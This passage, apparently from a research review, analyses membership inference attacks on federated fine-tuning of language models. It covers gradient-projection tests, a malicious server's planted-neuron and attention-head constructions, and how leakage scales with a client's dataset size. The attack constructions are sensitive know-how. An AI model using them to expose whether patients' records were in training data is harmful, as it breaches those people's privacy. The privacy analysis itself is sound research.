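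SST has 8,544 training sentences, so 30 clients would hold about 285 each, too few to fill a batch of 1,024. The experiment must have divided the data differently or repeated sentences, and either would make the results harder to apply to a real client.

This experiment varies batch size, $b$, rather than local dataset size, $n_k$. Another of Deng and colleagues' tests comes closer to varying $n_k$ alone. They split CoLA's 8,551 sentences among 5 to 200 clients and kept the batch size at 16, so the average client's dataset shrank from about 1,710 sentences to 43. ProjRes worked equally well throughout. Its scores were already almost perfect with the largest datasets, so the test could not have shown that clients with smaller datasets leak more, but it does show that having 1,710 sentences instead of 43 gave no protection.

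A larger dataset makes the attack slower. If each update covers one batch of 16 notes, a hospital with 200 notes goes through all of them in 13 rounds, while one with 4,000 needs 250. If training stops after 20 rounds, the server could have tested every note from the small hospital but only 8% of those from the large one.

### Where the geometry stops working

The gradients span exactly the same space as the hidden vectors only if there are no more token positions than neurons. There must also be fewer positions than the hidden vector has numbers, or the vectors could fill the whole space:

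$$p \le r \quad\text{and}\quad p < d$$

Here $p$ counts tokens, so one long note can add more to $p$ than many short sentences. Deng and colleagues present these conditions as a firm limit, but some of their results exceed it. SST sentences average about 19 words (the published figures are labelled as characters but match word counts), so 1,024 of them contain more than 19,000 words. The layers had at most 5,120 neurons, yet three of the five had an AUC above 0.95.

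One possible explanation is that a classifier often computes its output from a single position, such as the last token. In the model's final layer, the loss then reaches the trainable weights only through that position, so each sentence contributes one hidden vector instead of 19, and a batch of 1,024 sentences would fit within 2,560 neurons. But by the same reasoning, the attack should score almost perfectly on batches of 16 film reviews, and it did much worse on IMDB. The formula is therefore a better guide to when the attack is certain to work than to when it fails.

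The condition is a serious obstacle for attacks on ordinary LoRA. The "LoRA" in the experiment had 2,560 neurons. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), which reconstructs training data instead of testing a known record, puts the usual rank between 1 and 64. Li and colleagues used a rank of 16 for their hospital model, which would give the server 16 gradient vectors from each LoRA module. A note with 300 tokens has up to 300 hidden vectors, and most of them will not lie in the space that 16 gradients span. Members would then have large residuals, just as non-members do.

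A server could recover some of the lost information. If the clients apply LoRA to the query, key and value projections of the same layer, all three modules receive the same hidden vectors, so the server can combine their gradients to get 48 vectors instead of 16. The final layer of a classifier may also expose only one vector per text, which would let a batch of 16 notes fit within a rank of 16. Even so, the published results are not evidence about LoRA at ordinary ranks. One of LoRA's two matrices also starts at zero, which makes the gradient of the input-side matrix zero in the first step, so the attack has no usable gradient until a later round.

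The experiments also assume that each client sends one gradient per round. Deng and colleagues did not test FedAvg, but the algebra suggests what would survive several local steps. With plain gradient descent, the change in neuron $j$'s weights after $S$ steps is

$$\Delta_j = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{p_s} \delta^{(s)}_{ij}\, x^{(s)}_i$$

where $p_s$ is the number of token positions in step $s$. This is still a weighted sum of hidden vectors, now from every batch in the round. In the first trainable layer, the vectors themselves don't change during local training, because all the earlier layers are frozen. The server can therefore still compute them from the global model, and repeated passes over the same notes add no new vectors. In later layers, the vectors drift as training changes the layers before them, so even a member would leave a small residual.

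The larger problem for the attacker is the number of vectors. After one pass, $p$ covers the client's whole local dataset instead of one batch. A hospital with 200 notes of 300 tokens each has 60,000 token positions, far more than the 4,096 numbers in a hidden vector of Llama 3. The exact test would probably work only for a client with very little text, such as ten short sentences. In this setting a large $n_k$ does protect the client, because it determines how many vectors go into the update.

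The client's choice of optimiser also affects what the server can learn. Many clients fine-tune with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. This changes the direction of each neuron's update, so the update generally lies outside the space spanned by the hidden vectors, even after a single step. A client that sends raw gradients and leaves the optimiser to the server doesn't have this protection.

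Deng and colleagues did not test summarisation. A summarisation batch usually contains more tokens, since it includes the summaries as well as the documents. The loss depends on every token in the summary, so even the final layer receives many vectors from each record. At the same batch size, the exact test would probably work less well on summarisation, as it did on IMDB, than on short classification texts. The loss-based and gradient-based attacks might do better on summaries, because they can combine evidence from many tokens.

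### A neuron that responds only to the target

An active server can make membership inference easier by choosing the parameters it sends. Vu and colleagues set up a neuron that stays inactive on every input except the target, so the client's gradient for that neuron is nonzero exactly when the target is in the client's data.

The attack uses two fully connected layers, meaning linear layers in which every neuron receives every input number. An activation function called ReLU follows each layer and replaces negative outputs with zero. Let $T$ be the target's hidden vector, which the server can compute because the pre-trained parameters are public. The server sets the first layer so that half of its neurons compute the amount by which each number in an input $x$ exceeds the corresponding number in $T$. The other half compute the amount by which it falls short. Added together, their outputs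 give the total absolute difference between $x$ and $T$. One neuron in the second layer subtracts this total from a small constant $\tau$:

$$z = \max\{0,\; \tau - \lVert x - T\rVert_1\}$$

Suppose $T$ is $(1,0,1)$ and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the client's data contain $(1,0,1)$, the difference is 0 and the neuron outputs 0.5. The input $(0,1,1)$ differs from the target by 2, so the neuron outputs 0. A small change in the neuron's bias, the constant added to its input, would affect the loss only in the first case, so the bias has a nonzero gradient only if the target is in the client's data.

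According to Vu and colleagues' first theorem, this attack has an advantage of 1 in the membership game, so it is always right. The number of operations to set it up grows only with the square of the length of $T$. The attacker doesn't need shadow models, labelled examples or knowledge of how the client's data are distributed.

The theorem holds for a client with any number of records. Other records cannot hide the target, because each of them contributes exactly zero to the bias's gradient. If the target alone would produce a gradient of $c$, the average over $n$ records is

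$$\frac{c + 0 + \dots + 0}{n} = \frac{c}{n}$$

This value is $c/200$ for a hospital that computes its gradient on 200 notes and $c/4{,}000$ for one with 4,000 notes. Both are easy to distinguish from zero, since computers can store far smaller numbers. In the attacks based on loss or similarity, by contrast, every other record adds variation, so the target is harder to find when it makes up a smaller share of the average.

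A larger dataset could indirectly make false positives more likely, because a hospital with more notes is more likely to have a near-copy of the target. A different note whose hidden vector is within $\tau$ of $T$ would also activate the neuron. The server can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller $\tau$. The proof assumes that $\tau$ is smaller than the distance between any two different inputs.

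The planted neuron should also work over several local steps, although the theorem covers only one gradient. If no record activates the neuron, its bias has a zero gradient at every step and should end the round unchanged, whereas the target changes the bias if it appears in any batch. A full local pass would then let the server check a client dataset of any size for the target. This inference fails if training other neurons changes the first layer enough to activate the planted one without the target, or if the optimiser shrinks all parameters at every step.

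The guarantee depends more on the shape of the trainable layers. The first layer needs twice as many neurons as $T$ has numbers, or 1,536 for BERT, though an attacker with a narrower layer can match only part of $T$. An activation function must follow the second layer. The standard adapter has one only between its two matrices, and LoRA has none. In either case, the server would probably need to persuade clients to train a different module. Vu and colleagues' version of the game allows this, because it lets the server specify the model's architecture if the protocol permits it.

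### The attack on attention

Vu and colleagues designed a second attack for cases where the first trainable layer is an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens using several heads in parallel. The server sets one head to return every token's vector almost unchanged. It sets a second head to do the same, but without using the direction of the target's vector. For the target token, this second head therefore attends to all tokens about equally and returns their average. The difference between the two heads' outputs is then large, and it activates neurons that stay inactive for other tokens. Two more heads detect differences of the opposite sign, which ReLU would otherwise remove.

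This attack can make mistakes, because another token may happen to behave like the target. The second theorem gives a minimum for its advantage:

$$\text{advantage} \;\ge\; P_{\text{proj}} + P_{\text{proj}}^{\,2nL} - P_{\text{box}} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of records used to compute the update and $L$ is the number of tokens in each. $P_{\text{proj}}$ is the probability that a random token has only a very small component in the direction of another, and $P_{\text{box}}$ is the probability that a random token lies close to the average. The attack works best when $P_{\text{proj}}$ is near 1 and $P_{\text{box}}$ is near 0. For several kinds of artificial data, both conditions come to hold as the dimension of the token vectors increases.

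Unlike the first theorem, this one gives a weaker guarantee as $n$ grows, because each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose $P_{\text{proj}}$ is 0.99999, $P_{\text{box}}$ is 0 and each record has 32 tokens. The guaranteed advantage is 0.97 with 40 records, 0.88 with 200 and only 0.08 with 4,000. These are lower bounds, so the attack may do much better. Vu and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews with BERT and found that it could still identify members in batches of 500 when the heads were set to reproduce their inputs very closely.

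### Results against an active server

Vu and colleagues tested both attacks on five language models with up to 137 million parameters. The texts came from four datasets of film reviews, general reviews, Twitter messages and banking queries, and the client computed each gradient on 40 texts. For comparison, Vu and colleagues also adapted an earlier active attack that needs a separately trained neural network. The table gives accuracy without any defence, averaged over the four datasets and three positions in each model.

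| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-1 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted neuron | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 86% |
| Earlier attack with a trained network | 94% | 78% | 87% | 100% | 78% |

Each figure comes from 480 runs of the membership game, so a score of 100% means the true accuracy is very likely above 99%. The planted neuron worked equally well when the server used the hidden vector of a single token instead of the whole text. A token's vector carries information about the surrounding words, so it can be enough to identify a particular text. Noise added for differential privacy made both attacks less accurate.

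The experiments confirm that the theorem works in practice for batches of 40, but they do not vary the size of the client's dataset, so the evidence that more records would not help the client comes only from the proof. The experiments also use small, older models, though the construction of the planted neuron does not depend on model size.

An active server gets near-certain answers, but its attack is less convenient than a passive one. The first layer's parameters encode only one target, so checking 1,000 notes would take many rounds or many altered layers. The altered parameters also follow a conspicuous pattern, which a client could notice by inspecting them. A passive server that uses ProjRes can save a single update and test any number of notes against it, even years later.

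## Why should a small local dataset leak more?

The planted neuron can detect a record in a dataset of any size, but most other attacks have to find the record's effect among those of the client's other records. This is easier when the client has few records, because each record makes up a larger share of the client's update, the client may train on it more often, and the model is more likely to overfit it.

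### A record's share of the update

Suppose client $k$ computes one gradient over its whole dataset, as in the original form of FedSGD. The gradient is an average over its records:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \nabla \ell(w_t; x_i)$$

Each record has a weight of $1/n_k$ in this update, which is 0.5% for a hospital with 200 notes and 0.025% for one with 4,000. If the server weights clients by size, it then multiplies the gradient by $n_k/N$, and the local dataset size cancels out:

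$$\frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k} = \frac{1}{N}$$

Every record in the federation then has the same weight in the global model, whichever client holds it. If the server gives each of the $K$ clients equal weight instead, a record's weight is

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k} = \frac{1}{K\,n_k}$$

and records from small clients count for more in the global model too.

FedAvg changes the calculation because a client that makes a fixed number of passes over its data takes more steps when it has more records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that a client's effective weight is proportional to its share of the data times its number of local steps. With fixed passes, both factors grow with $n_k$, so the client's weight grows with $n_k^2$ and the weight of each of its records grows with $n_k$. The table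 gives the weight of one note under each rule for three hospitals with 5,000 notes in total.

| Notes held | In the hospital's own gradient | In the global model, weighted by size | In the global model, equal client weights | In the global model, weighted by size, fixed passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.167% | 0.0012% |
| 800 | 0.125% | 0.02% | 0.042% | 0.0048% |
| 4,000 | 0.025% | 0.02% | 0.008% | 0.024% |

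If every hospital makes the same number of passes over its data, a note from the largest hospital counts 20 times as much in the global model as one from the smallest. The difference disappears if every hospital takes the same number of training steps instead, or if the server divides each update by the number of steps used to compute it, as Wang and colleagues propose.

The extra exposure of small clients should therefore be clearest in their own updates, which the server sees. Small clients may be no more exposed than large ones, or even less exposed, to an attacker who has only the global model.

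Some servers select clients with probability proportional to the size of their datasets and then average the selected updates equally. Over many rounds, this also gives each record an average weight of $1/N$, but a record has weight only in the rounds when its client is selected. If the server draws two clients per round, the smallest hospital fills only 4% of the places. When it takes part alongside another hospital, each of its notes has a weight of 0.25% in that round's average.

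When a client computes its gradient on a single batch, a larger local dataset only makes a particular record less likely to be in that batch. Each record in a batch of $b$ has a weight of $1/b$, however many records the client holds, and a small batch allows the projection test to work. With batches of 16, the chance that a particular record is included is 8% for a hospital with 200 notes and 0.4% for one with 4,000. If the record is not in the batch, the update does not depend on it, so these percentages are also an attacker's maximum advantage from a single round in guessing whether the record is in the hospital's dataset. Over enough rounds, the client uses all its records and this protection disappears.

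### How often training repeats a record

Many federations fix the number of training steps instead of the number of passes. In *OpenFedLLM* (2024), a framework for federated fine-tuning of language models, each selected client takes 10 steps per round. Its experiments on following instructions use batches of 16. After taking part in ten rounds, a client has taken 100 steps and processed 1,600 records, counting repeats. The average number of times it has used each record is

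$$\frac{100 \times 16}{n_k}$$

After 1,600 training examples, a client with 50 records has used each one 32 times. A client with 5,000 records has used each one 0.32 times on average. If it works through its data in order, it has used 1,600 records once and has not used the other 3,400. The model cannot leak anything about those 3,400, so a test that counts them as members because they are in the client's dataset will make the large client look safer than it is for the records it did use.

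*OpenFedLLM* shows that the number of times a client uses each record can vary considerably under one schedule. On general instructions, 20 clients held 20,000 records in total, and two took part in each of 200 rounds. A client with an average-sized dataset would have used each record about three times. On financial texts, 50 clients held 10,000 records in total and five took part in each round, so a client with an average-sized dataset would have used each record 16 times.

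Setting a fixed number of passes removes this difference. With three passes, both the client with 50 records and the one with 5,000 use each record three times.

Even with a fixed number of local steps, repetition does not necessarily make a small client's records easier to detect in the global model. The client with 50 records uses each one 100 times as often as the client with 5,000, but under size weighting its update counts for a hundredth as much. These two factors would cancel if every use of a record had the same effect, but the effect changes as the model learns the record, so they cancel only approximately. The server receives the update before weighting it, so a membership inference attack by the server can use the full effect of the repetition.

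Repetition also narrows the gap between simple attacks and better ones. In *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024), attacks that did not adjust for each record's difficulty performed poorly against OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, after one epoch but became more competitive after several. A client whose records are repeated many times may therefore be vulnerable even to simple attacks.

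Repetition and share usually change together, but a pre-training experiment separated them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, invented biographies and other texts into a large English corpus, choosing at random how many times each would appear, up to 256. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions in both. The models trained on the smaller corpus memorised the inserted texts better. Since the number of repeats was the same, the difference must come from the amount of other text.

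The other text may protect a record partly because the model can forget the record while training on that text. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with the insertions at different stages of training and found that models could forget sensitive text once it stopped appearing in the training data. The same could happen within a single federated update. With one pass in batches of four, an average note is followed by about 25 more training steps at a hospital with 200 notes, and by about 500 at a hospital with 4,000. However, the corpus in *Hubble* is the model's entire training set, so its size corresponds more closely to $N$ than to $n_k$.

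### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. The difference in average loss is the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\text{new record})] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\text{training record})]$$

A small dataset makes a large gap more likely. With 50 notes, an unusual abbreviation may happen to appear only in cardiology notes, and the model may learn to rely on it. With 5,000 notes, such coincidences are less common and the model is less able to fit them all.

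Yeom and colleagues proved that a gap is enough for an attack to work. Suppose the loss can never exceed some value $B$. The attacker looks up the record's loss $\ell$ and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$. New records have a higher average loss, so they receive this answer more often, and the difference between the two rates is the attacker's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{gap}}{B}$$

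For a classifier, one can set the loss to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. This gives the familiar attack that answers "member" whenever the model's label is correct, and its advantage equals the model's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on new data. If a small hospital's local model correctly labels 98% of its training notes and 80% of new ones, the advantage is 0.18. If a large hospital's model scores 91% and 89%, the advantage is 0.02. The usual training loss for language models has no upper limit, so the theorem applies to it only if the attacker caps it.

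Averaging can remove some of the overfitting before other participants see the model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from the same starting point, each on its own 600 images. They stopped after 20 passes, about when such models begin to overfit their local data. The average of the two models had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. This is another reason to expect a small client's overfitting to be more visible to the server, which sees the local model, than to other clients.

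Leakage does not require a large gap, however. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this with a training program secretly designed to help the attacker. For each training record, the program uses a set of secret keys to generate scrambled inputs with arbitrary labels, and also trains the model on those. An attacker who has the keys can generate the same inputs for any candidate record and check whether the model returns the arbitrary labels. With four possible labels and ten keys, a non-member has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing this check. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so the gap stays about as small as before. Image classifiers trained this way lost very little accuracy. Clients in a federation could face this attack if they run training software that someone else supplies.

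A model can also leak without a large gap when the software isn't malicious. The gap is an average, so a model that has memorised ten of its 10,000 training notes may have a negligible gap and still expose those ten. The projection test on gradients doesn't depend on overfitting.

### Why the signal fades with the square root

A record's weight in an average is inversely proportional to the number of records, but a good attacker's advantage falls more slowly as records are added. Tobaben and colleagues show why, using a classifier that can be analysed exactly. Each record is a vector, and the records in a class follow a normal distribution around the true class mean $m$. For each class, the classifier stores only the average $\hat m$ of its $S$ training examples. It scores a record $x$ by the inner product $\langle x, \hat m\rangle$, which is higher when $x$ and $\hat m$ point in similar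 directions. This resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a pre-trained model, where the frozen layers produce the vectors.

The attacker knows $x$ and its score, and the calculation has four steps.

1. Compare two training sets that differ in one example, which is $x$ in the first and a random record of the same class in the second. Including $x$ raises its expected score by

$$\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{S}\,\langle x,\; x - m\rangle$$

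2. The score also depends on which other examples happen to be in the class. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how records vary around the class mean, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt S}\sqrt{x^{T}\Sigma x}$$

This standard deviation is exact when $x$ is not in the training set and slightly too large when it is, but the difference is negligible for large $S$.

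3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the separation between member and non-member scores, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{c(x)}{\sqrt S}, \qquad c(x) = \frac{|\langle x,\; x-m\rangle|}{\sqrt{x^{T}\Sigma x}}$$

4. On a balanced test, the best threshold is halfway between the two means. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, the accuracy is $\Phi(\text{separation}/2)$.

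With 100 times as many examples, the record's effect on the score is 100 times smaller, but the random variation is only ten times smaller. The separation therefore shrinks by a factor of ten. The table uses an illustrative value of $c(x) = 5$.

| Examples per class, $S$ | Separation | Balanced accuracy | Attack advantage | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.38 | 9.2% |
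| 100 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 55% | 0.10 | 1.9% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.04 | 1.3% |

When the separation is small, $\Phi$ is nearly a straight line, and the advantage is about 0.4 times the separation. Here that is roughly $2/\sqrt S$, so four times as many examples halve the advantage. The same holds at any fixed false positive rate once $S$ is large enough:

$$\log(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \approx -\tfrac12 \log S + \text{constant}$$

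This is a power law, which is a straight line with a slope of $-\tfrac12$ on log-log axes. At low false positive rates, the decline is steeper at first. Between 25 and 100 examples, the last column falls from 8.2 percentage points above guessing to 2.4, a factor of more than three.

In this model, the generalisation gap is a poor guide to the risk, because a client could find almost no overfitting and still be noticeably exposed. The gap, which is the average difference between member and non-member scores, shrinks as $1/S$, whereas the advantage of the best attack shrinks as $1/\sqrt S$. Going from 100 to 2,500 examples per class makes the gap 25 times smaller but the advantage only five times smaller.

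### From class averages to gradients

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derived the same square-root law for any average of $n$ vectors, with no need for classes. In their result, the separation is the target's distance from the population mean divided by $\sqrt n$. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each of the vector's $d$ numbers in standard deviations. Its square averages $d$, so for a typical record

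$$\text{separation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The illustrative constant of 5 corresponds to vectors of 25 independent numbers. Azize and Basu point out that a step of gradient descent also uses an average, so their analysis applies to a client's gradient, where $n$ is the number of records averaged.

Real gradients contain far more than 25 numbers. Azize and Basu tested their theory with 1,000 records of 5,000 numbers each, for which the formula gives a separation of 2.24 and an accuracy of 87%. A LoRA update can contain tens of millions of numbers, so the formula would predict near-certain detection even for large clients. This probably overstates the risk, because the derivation assumes that the numbers vary independently and that the attacker knows their means and variances. Gradients of different texts are highly correlated, and an attacker would need a great many reference records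 to learn how they vary.

The class-mean model can also be used to compare a client's update with the global model. Suppose the three hospitals each sort their notes into two equally common classes, their notes come from the same population, and $c(x)$ is 5. The smallest hospital has 100 examples per class, and the federation has 2,500. If the server averages the hospitals' class means with equal weights, the separation for a record at hospital $k$ is

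$$5\cdot\frac{1/S_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j 1/S_j}}$$

where $S_k$ is that hospital's number of examples per class. The table gives the attacker's accuracy on a balanced test.

| Notes held | Hospital's own update | Global model, weighted by size | Global model, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 52% | 59% |
| 800 | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 52% | 50% |

Weighting each hospital by its dataset size makes the smallest hospital's notes as hard to detect in the global model as everyone else's. If all hospitals have equal weight, averaging gives the smallest hospital's notes almost no protection, because that hospital's class mean varies most and accounts for most of the variation in the global average.

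### Where the model stops applying

The power law depends on the number of examples per class, which can be very different from the number of records per client. Suppose the hospital with 4,000 notes has only 25 about a rare disease, and the disease is one of its classes. In the model, an attack on those 25 notes is 69% accurate, compared with 60% at the hospital whose 200 notes are split equally between two classes. Adding thousands of routine notes to the large hospital's dataset would not protect the rare-disease patients from the attack.

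Summarisation has no classes, so $S$ has no direct equivalent. Azize and Basu's result still applies to a single gradient averaged over the client's summaries, with $n_k$ in place of $S$. But neither derivation covers a model trained for many steps, each starting from parameters that earlier records have changed. Tobaben and colleagues warn that in large networks trained from scratch, the effect of including a record might not shrink to zero, however much data the network has. Even if the effect does shrink to zero, the exponent may differ from one half.

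Language models are usually pre-trained on so much text that each record has little influence. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked models at this stage using LiRA with many reference models. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models trained for one epoch on an amount of data suited to their size, but changing the amount of data or training for more epochs could raise it. A small client that fine-tunes for several epochs is far from those conditions.

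Unusual records are at much greater risk than the averages suggest. The constant $c(x)$ depends on how far a record lies from its class mean. If a typical record has a constant of 5 and an unusual one has 20, the unusual record needs 16 times as many examples in its class for the same protection. With 400 examples, the attacker is right 55% of the time about the typical record and 69% of the time about the unusual one. The model also assumes normally distributed data, in which extreme outliers are very rare. Real collections of notes may contain many more. In Tobaben and colleagues' experiments, the risk to the most exposed record fell more slowly than the square-root law predicts.

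How well other records protect the target also depends on how many of them the attacker knows. In the class-mean model, all the random variation in the score comes from the unknown examples. An attacker who knows all but $u$ of the other examples in the class can subtract the known ones from the average, and the separation becomes roughly $c(x)/\sqrt u$ instead of $c(x)/\sqrt S$. A class with 400 examples, of which the attacker knows 300, is about as exposed as a class with 100 of which the attacker knows none. An attacker who knows every other example can subtract them all and see whether the remaining one is the target, however large the dataset is.

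## How strongly does leakage depend on dataset size in experiments?

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how leakage depends on dataset size for language models. A direct test would fine-tune one language model in a federation, vary only the number of records each client holds, and report attack accuracy against the 50% baseline for both classification and summarisation. The available evidence is indirect and comes from federated image classifiers, models trained by a single organisation, and tests of other attacks.

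In the closest experiment on language models, Deng and colleagues split CoLA, a classification dataset, among different numbers of clients. Their attack scored almost perfectly, so its scores could hardly rise for clients with less data. The experiment used no other dataset and did not cover summarisation.

Comparing different datasets within a study doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Jiang and Shen simulated 30 clients, each of which trained on one batch of 16 texts in each of 50 rounds. If the clients shared each dataset equally, each client held about 285 CoLA sentences or 750 IMDb reviews, and would have used each sentence nearly three times and each review about once. A difference in leakage between the two datasets could therefore come from the number of records, the number of repeats or the length of the texts.

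### Ten clients of unequal size

The clearest evidence on local dataset size comes from image classifiers. In *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2025) used FedAvg to train ten clients together. The clients had the same mix of image classes but different numbers of images, typically between 1,000 and 10,000. The paper's standard schedule is one local pass per round for 150 rounds, so clients with small and large datasets used each image equally often.

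The attack examined the last update each client sent to the server. It labelled an image a member if the image's loss was below the average for a few images the attacker already knew were members. Németh and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of members and non-members.

They ran the training five times for each of four network sizes, which gave 50 client models per size. They calculated the correlation between the logarithm of a client's dataset size and the attack advantage. A correlation of −1 would mean that the advantage fell in an exact straight line as the logarithm of dataset size grew, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

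| Dataset | 30,000 parameters | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | −0.71 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.75 |

All twelve correlations are negative, so smaller clients consistently leaked more. Repetition cannot explain the pattern if every client made the same number of passes over its data. The more likely causes are that each image contributed more to a small client's update and that small clients overfitted more.

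A correlation measures how closely the clients follow a line, regardless of its slope, so these correlations don't show how many percentage points of attack advantage a client would lose by doubling its dataset. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in attack advantage that is associated with dataset size, which is between 29% and 81% here.

The absolute risk can be small even when the correlation is strong. In the paper's main experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which mixed networks of 30,000 and 100,000 parameters, the average AUC of three attacks was only between 0.51 and 0.54.

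Németh and colleagues excluded clients with fewer than 400 images because the attack gave inconsistent results on them. This removed three of the 50 clients in the CIFAR experiments. With 47 clients, a measured correlation of −0.54 is compatible with a true value from about −0.30 to −0.72. The real uncertainty is larger, because clients in the same federation share a global model and their results are not independent. Because of the exclusion, the experiment also provides no evidence about a client as small as the hospital with 200 notes.

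The attacker knew more images from larger clients. According to the text, it knew 1% of each client's images, which is 10 for a client with 1,000 and 100 for a client with 10,000. The printed formula would limit the attacker to three images, but this seems to be a misprint. More known members give a more reliable threshold, so the attack was probably better tuned against large clients. The experiment may therefore understate how much more small clients leak than large ones.

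The paper describes a negative correlation between network size and attack advantage, but its results show the advantage rising as networks grow. The wording is probably the mistake, because the results agree with the earlier research that the paper cites.

### How quickly leakage falls

Tobaben and colleagues measured the slope of the decline as well as its direction. They took image networks that others had pre-trained and fine-tuned a new final layer on datasets with different numbers of examples per class, $S$, and different numbers of classes, $C$. They attacked the finished classifiers using LiRA with 256 shadow models. Their measure was the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or how far the attack was above guessing, at several fixed false positive rates. They fitted a power law to the results, which can be written as

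$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR} \approx a\, S^{\beta_S}\, C^{\beta_C}$$

Here $a$ is a constant, and $\beta_S$ is the slope on log-log axes. At the higher false positive rates, this slope was about −0.5, as their class-average model predicts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the equation explained 93% of the variation in the results used to fit it and 79% of the variation in results from a different pre-trained network, which were not used in the fit. A second attack showed the same decline, though less steadily.

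As datasets grow, leakage declines more slowly for the most exposed records than it does on average. Tobaben and colleagues trained 257 classifiers on Patch Camelyon, a set of medical images with two classes, and calculated the attack's success on each image. For three quantiles of the images ranked by exposure, the slopes were between −0.48 and −0.57. For the most exposed image, the slope was −0.27, or −0.35 when the analysis included only datasets with at least 32,768 examples per class.

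The table shows what these slopes mean for the attack's margin over guessing.

| Increase in examples per class | Margin left at a slope of −0.5 | Margin left at a slope of −0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 50% | 69% |
| 20 times | 22% | 45% |
| 100 times | 10% | 29% |

Increasing the dataset from 200 notes to 4,000, with the same two classes, would reduce the average margin by 78% but the most exposed patient's margin by only 55%. This estimate assumes that the slopes measured on images also hold for text, which Tobaben and colleagues did not test.

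They also estimated how large a dataset would have to be to limit the attack, without added noise, as much as differential privacy with $\epsilon = 1$ would. That guarantee caps the true positive rate at about 27% when the false positive rate is 10%. With two classes, protecting the average record to this degree would take about 160 examples per class, and protecting the most exposed record would take about seven million. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even the average record would require 19,000. These figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines and do not guarantee protection for any record.

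Datasets with more classes leaked more, although this trend was less clear than the trend for examples per class. If one hospital sorts 4,000 notes into 40 specialties and another sorts 200 notes into two, both have 100 examples per class. According to the fitted equation, the first hospital's notes would therefore be at least as exposed as the second's.

The slopes may include the effect of changes in the training schedule as well as dataset size, because Tobaben and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs to suit the data. An organisation would do the same in practice. The equation also underestimated leakage from networks that other researchers had trained from scratch.

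### A slower decline in a language model

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 plain-text passages from Wikipedia. They used a single party, so the training was not federated. The table gives the AUC of three attacks, the last of which is their own.

| Training passages | Loss threshold | Loss calibrated against the pre-trained model | Tokens the model gets wrong |
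|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

All three attacks became weaker as the dataset grew, but more slowly than the square-root law predicts. With 25 times as many records, the law predicts that the separation between member and non-member scores will fall to a fifth. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC of the best attack should have fallen from 0.870 to about 0.59, but it fell only to 0.724. Under the same assumption, the AUCs imply that the separation fell by about half for each attack.

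The choice of attack mattered more than the amount of data in this test. The best attack did much better against the model trained on 250,000 passages than the loss threshold did against the model trained on 10,000. An organisation that tested its model only with the loss threshold could conclude that a large dataset had made the model safe when a better attack would still succeed.

The slow decline may be partly due to the length of training. The listed settings for this model are three passes over the data in batches of 16, or about 1,900 steps for the smallest dataset and 47,000 for the largest. Training on more passages therefore updated the model many more times, giving it more opportunity to change, and the square-root law does not account for this.

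### Small datasets and repeated training

Pre-training experiments help separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of how many times a model trains on the data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the pre-training study described above. It used models with 140 million parameters, each trained for a single pass on between 50,000 and 10 million web texts, and attacked them using LiRA with 128 reference models.

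Leakage peaked at an AUC of 0.753 with about one million texts, and the AUC was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. The smallest datasets probably leaked less because the models trained on them had barely begun to learn. These models started from random parameters, and one pass over 50,000 texts in batches of 128 takes only about 390 steps.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already predicts ordinary text well, so this effect should be weaker in a federation. It could still matter for a client that trains very little. For example, a client with 50 records takes only four steps in one pass with batches of 16, which may change the loss on its records too little for an attack to detect.

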